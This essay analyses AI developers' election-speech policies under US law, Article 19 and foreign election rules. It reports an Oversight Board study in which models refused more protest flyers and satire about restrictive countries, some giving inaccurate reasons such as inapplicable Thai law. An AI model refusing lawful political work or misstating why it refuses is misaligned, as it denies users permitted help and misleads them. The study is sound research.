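Some American conservatives want AI companies to adopt the First Amendment voluntarily. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, pressed Claude on why a private company should not do so. Claude's reasons included its worldwide audience and AI's ability to produce personalised manipulation at scale. The same group reported a complaint by David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, that big technology companies will "decide whether you're worthy" of their best models. The group was covering Anthropic's safeguards against dangerous uses rather than its election rules, but a political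 campaign that was refused help with a leaflet could make the same complaint.

This standard is appealing because courts have spent decades working out what the law may punish, while a company can quickly rewrite its policy. But a model has to compose the words itself, unlike a telephone company, which carries its customers' words. If a user asks for a fake endorsement from a real mayor, American law may not punish the result, so a developer following this standard would have to let its model write it.

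The standard is also hard to apply because whether a false accusation is punishable usually depends on what the speaker knew, which a developer cannot see.

xAI has come closest to this approach. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), researchers at The Future of Free Speech, reviewed the policies of eight developers in 2025 and found that only xAI had no rule on disinformation, although it told users not to mislead people about the source of its output. Its Grok 4 model also accepted all 64 of their lawful but controversial prompts. Its successor company's 2026 policy is stricter, because it forbids material misrepresentation.

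### Which country's law?

A rule that bans only what the law could punish also needs to specify which country's law applies, because established democracies disagree about election lies and campaign deepfakes.

Britain punishes some lies that the United States protects. In the 2010 general election, the Labour politician Phil Woolas held his seat by 103 votes after his leaflets claimed that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, had courted Muslim extremists who advocated violence. Under the Representation of the People Act 1983, it is an offence to make a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result, unless the speaker reasonably believed it. An election court voided the result and barred Woolas from Parliament for three years, and the High Court upheld that outcome in December 2010.

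The election court found that Woolas had not believed the claims, so he might have lost under *Sullivan* as well. But a British candidate who sincerely repeats a damaging rumour without checking it commits an offence, while a candidate who did the same in Ohio would not. The British law doesn't cover false claims about a rival's policies. It separately forbids knowingly making a false announcement of a candidate's withdrawal to help another candidate, which would fit the Connolly bulletin closely if its maker wanted Heather Humphreys to win.

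The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Britain and 45 other countries, limits how harshly states can punish such lies. During Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, a lawyer named Sergey Salov passed around copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma, who was seeking re-election, had died. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended five-year prison sentence. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European court held that this violated his right to free expression. He had not written the report, he doubted it, and he had only eight copies. The court added that the right covers sharing information that a person strongly suspects is untrue.

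Salov's forgery resembled the Irish bulletin, but a person who made such a bulletin and showed it to tens of thousands of voters could not rely on most of the points that decided the case in Salov's favor. Someone who sent the bulletin to eight friends and asked whether it was real probably could.

Brazil and South Korea go further on deepfakes. In February 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned campaigns from using synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate, even with that person's permission. A candidate who breaks the rule can lose the candidacy or the office. A South Korean law that took effect in January 2024 bans campaigning with realistic AI-generated audio, images and video in the 90 days before an election, and violators face up to seven years in prison.

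Suppose a candidate clones her own voice, labels the recording and uses it in an online video a month before the vote. American law generally allows this, but in Brazil she could be disqualified, and in South Korea she could be prosecuted if the voice is hard to tell from a real one. Jennifer Wexton, who used a cloned voice after illness damaged her own, would be a hard case for either ban if she campaigned with it.

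One worldwide policy cannot match all of these laws. A developer that enforced the strictest rule everywhere would refuse lawful work in most countries, and one that followed American law everywhere would help Brazilian candidates break Brazil's election rules. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators* reports a global survey in which people supported strict limits on what AI can create, so American law may be looser than many customers want.

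### Restrictions that cross borders

Many companies apply the same AI policies worldwide. *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) warns that foreign restrictions may therefore already shape the answers AI gives to people who are not subject to them, including American voters. Calvet-Bademunt and his colleagues studied 12 countries and regions and found that governments often control AI output with older laws, such as those on national security, instead of new AI laws.

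The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested for such effects. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts. In March 2026 its researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, actively punish criticism of the authorities, and the other five, including the United States and Japan, do not. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, in English.

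On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about the freer places and 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Trump on all five attempts and a flyer against Xi Jinping on none. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused, although that law did not apply to a user in Australia.

The researchers could not tell whether these refusals came from training data, deliberate choices or something else. Taiwan has strong free-speech protections, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of requests about it, compared with 47.5 per cent for the other four free places, so the models may partly be responding to how contentious a place is. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the sample had only ten places. The Board estimated that the odds of refusal were between about 3 and 27 times higher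 for restrictive places.

The results also support the point that users can go elsewhere. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests. An Australian organising a protest against the Chinese government could have got a flyer from either, provided she knew to try another model. Some refusals wrongly cited a general rule against criticising world leaders as the reason, which would have discouraged her from looking.

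Social media companies have sometimes dealt with conflicting laws by blocking a post only in the country that forbids it. A developer could similarly apply a filter only to accounts in Brazil during a Brazilian campaign. A refusal trained into the model cannot be limited this way, because the same model is used in every country. National election rules therefore belong in filters and account terms, and training should cover only conduct that the developer would refuse in any country.

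### The Article 19 test

A developer still has to decide which national rules deserve a filter. Thailand's ban on insulting the king and Britain's ban on lying about a rival's character are both valid law at home. Under Article 19, a government that restricts expression must meet three conditions:

1. The restriction must be set out in law, clearly enough for people to know what it forbids. For a company, Calvet-Bademunt and his co-authors accept a public, detailed written policy.
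2. It must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
3. It must be necessary and proportionate, which means that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim and that the restriction does not cost more than it gains.

American courts applying strict scrutiny consider similar questions, but they are more suspicious of any law that singles out a subject. A carefully written law on election deepfakes could therefore fail in an American court and still pass under Article 19. Thailand's law would fail under Article 19, because the UN committee that interprets the treaty rejects laws that penalise criticism of the authorities.

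The treaty binds states, not companies. Under the UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid infringing human rights and look for ways to honour them when local law conflicts. These apply to every company, but large companies and those that could do serious harm should do more. The principles therefore take account of market concentration without treating a developer as a public utility.

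Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues chose Article 19 over the First Amendment because the First Amendment protects speech that many other democracies prohibit, which makes it impractical for companies with users worldwide. They applied the test to disinformation rules they had collected in May and June 2025. Seven of the eight developers had such rules, and none of the seven passed the first condition. Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek gave some indication of what counted as disinformation, while OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba did not define it. None of the seven fully explained what harm its rule was meant to prevent.

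The researchers were more generous about necessity. They credited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for publishing work on reducing needless refusals, although the companies did not weigh the harm of restricting speech against the harm of the speech in their policies. One weakness of this approach is that a company can pass by describing its good intentions, and no court will check whether it chose the least intrusive option.

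The test still helps identify weak clauses in the current policies. Anthropic's ban on "misleading" political information fails the first condition because users cannot tell which selective statistics it covers. Its ban on content that falsely appears to come from a candidate does much better. Most people can understand it, it protects the rights of voters and the person depicted, and its example of undisclosed synthetic media suggests that users can comply by adding a disclosure.

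OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging has trouble meeting any of the three conditions. The company does not say how many messages count as scaled, and its stated aim of allowing time to adapt is not on the treaty's list. The ban on segmented letters is the hardest part to justify as necessary, because tailoring adds little to persuasion and campaigns can write the same letters with another company's model.

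Anthropic's free-expression review, announced with The Future of Free Speech and two other groups, would be most useful if it gave a reason for each restriction and named the less intrusive measures the company had rejected. Outsiders could then judge those reasons, which is particularly important when a critic of the company is also advising it.

### When an official leans on a developer

An official who forces a company to adopt a rule may violate the First Amendment. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not coerce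 them into punishing or suppressing it.

A governor may complain about a model's jokes but may not threaten to cancel the developer's state contracts over them. To distinguish a complaint from a threat, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

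Proving the connection is harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, a sufficient personal stake to sue. They could not show that official pressure had caused particular removals, because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often started before the officials contacted them. Chatbot users would find causation even harder to prove, because a refusal seldom comes with a reliable reason.

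*A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?* (Brown, 2026) reports that Anthropic sued the federal government in March 2026 over its reaction to the company's refusal to remove safeguards against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and called the company a national security risk, according to The Conversation. A government can choose its suppliers, but *Vullo* suggests that it may not use that power to punish a company for protected speech. Whether a safeguard counts as speech is part of the question *Garcia* left open.

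In the summer, the pressure concerned what models produce. According to speechmap's critical commentary *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a nineteen-day suspension, with classifier thresholds that the Commerce Department had reviewed in private. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" by AI systems. The Future of Free Speech objected that the policy would violate the First Amendment, and AEI pointed out that all but one of the agency's examples were hypothetical. None of these episodes involved campaign material, but an agency that can negotiate one filter's threshold in private could ask for changes to an election filter in the same way.

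The Oversight Board recommends that developers publish government requests that affect their models' output, and that they tell users when a refusal results from a legal restriction or official pressure. If a company recorded that it tightened its satire filter a week after a call from the governor's office, a satirist would have the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked.
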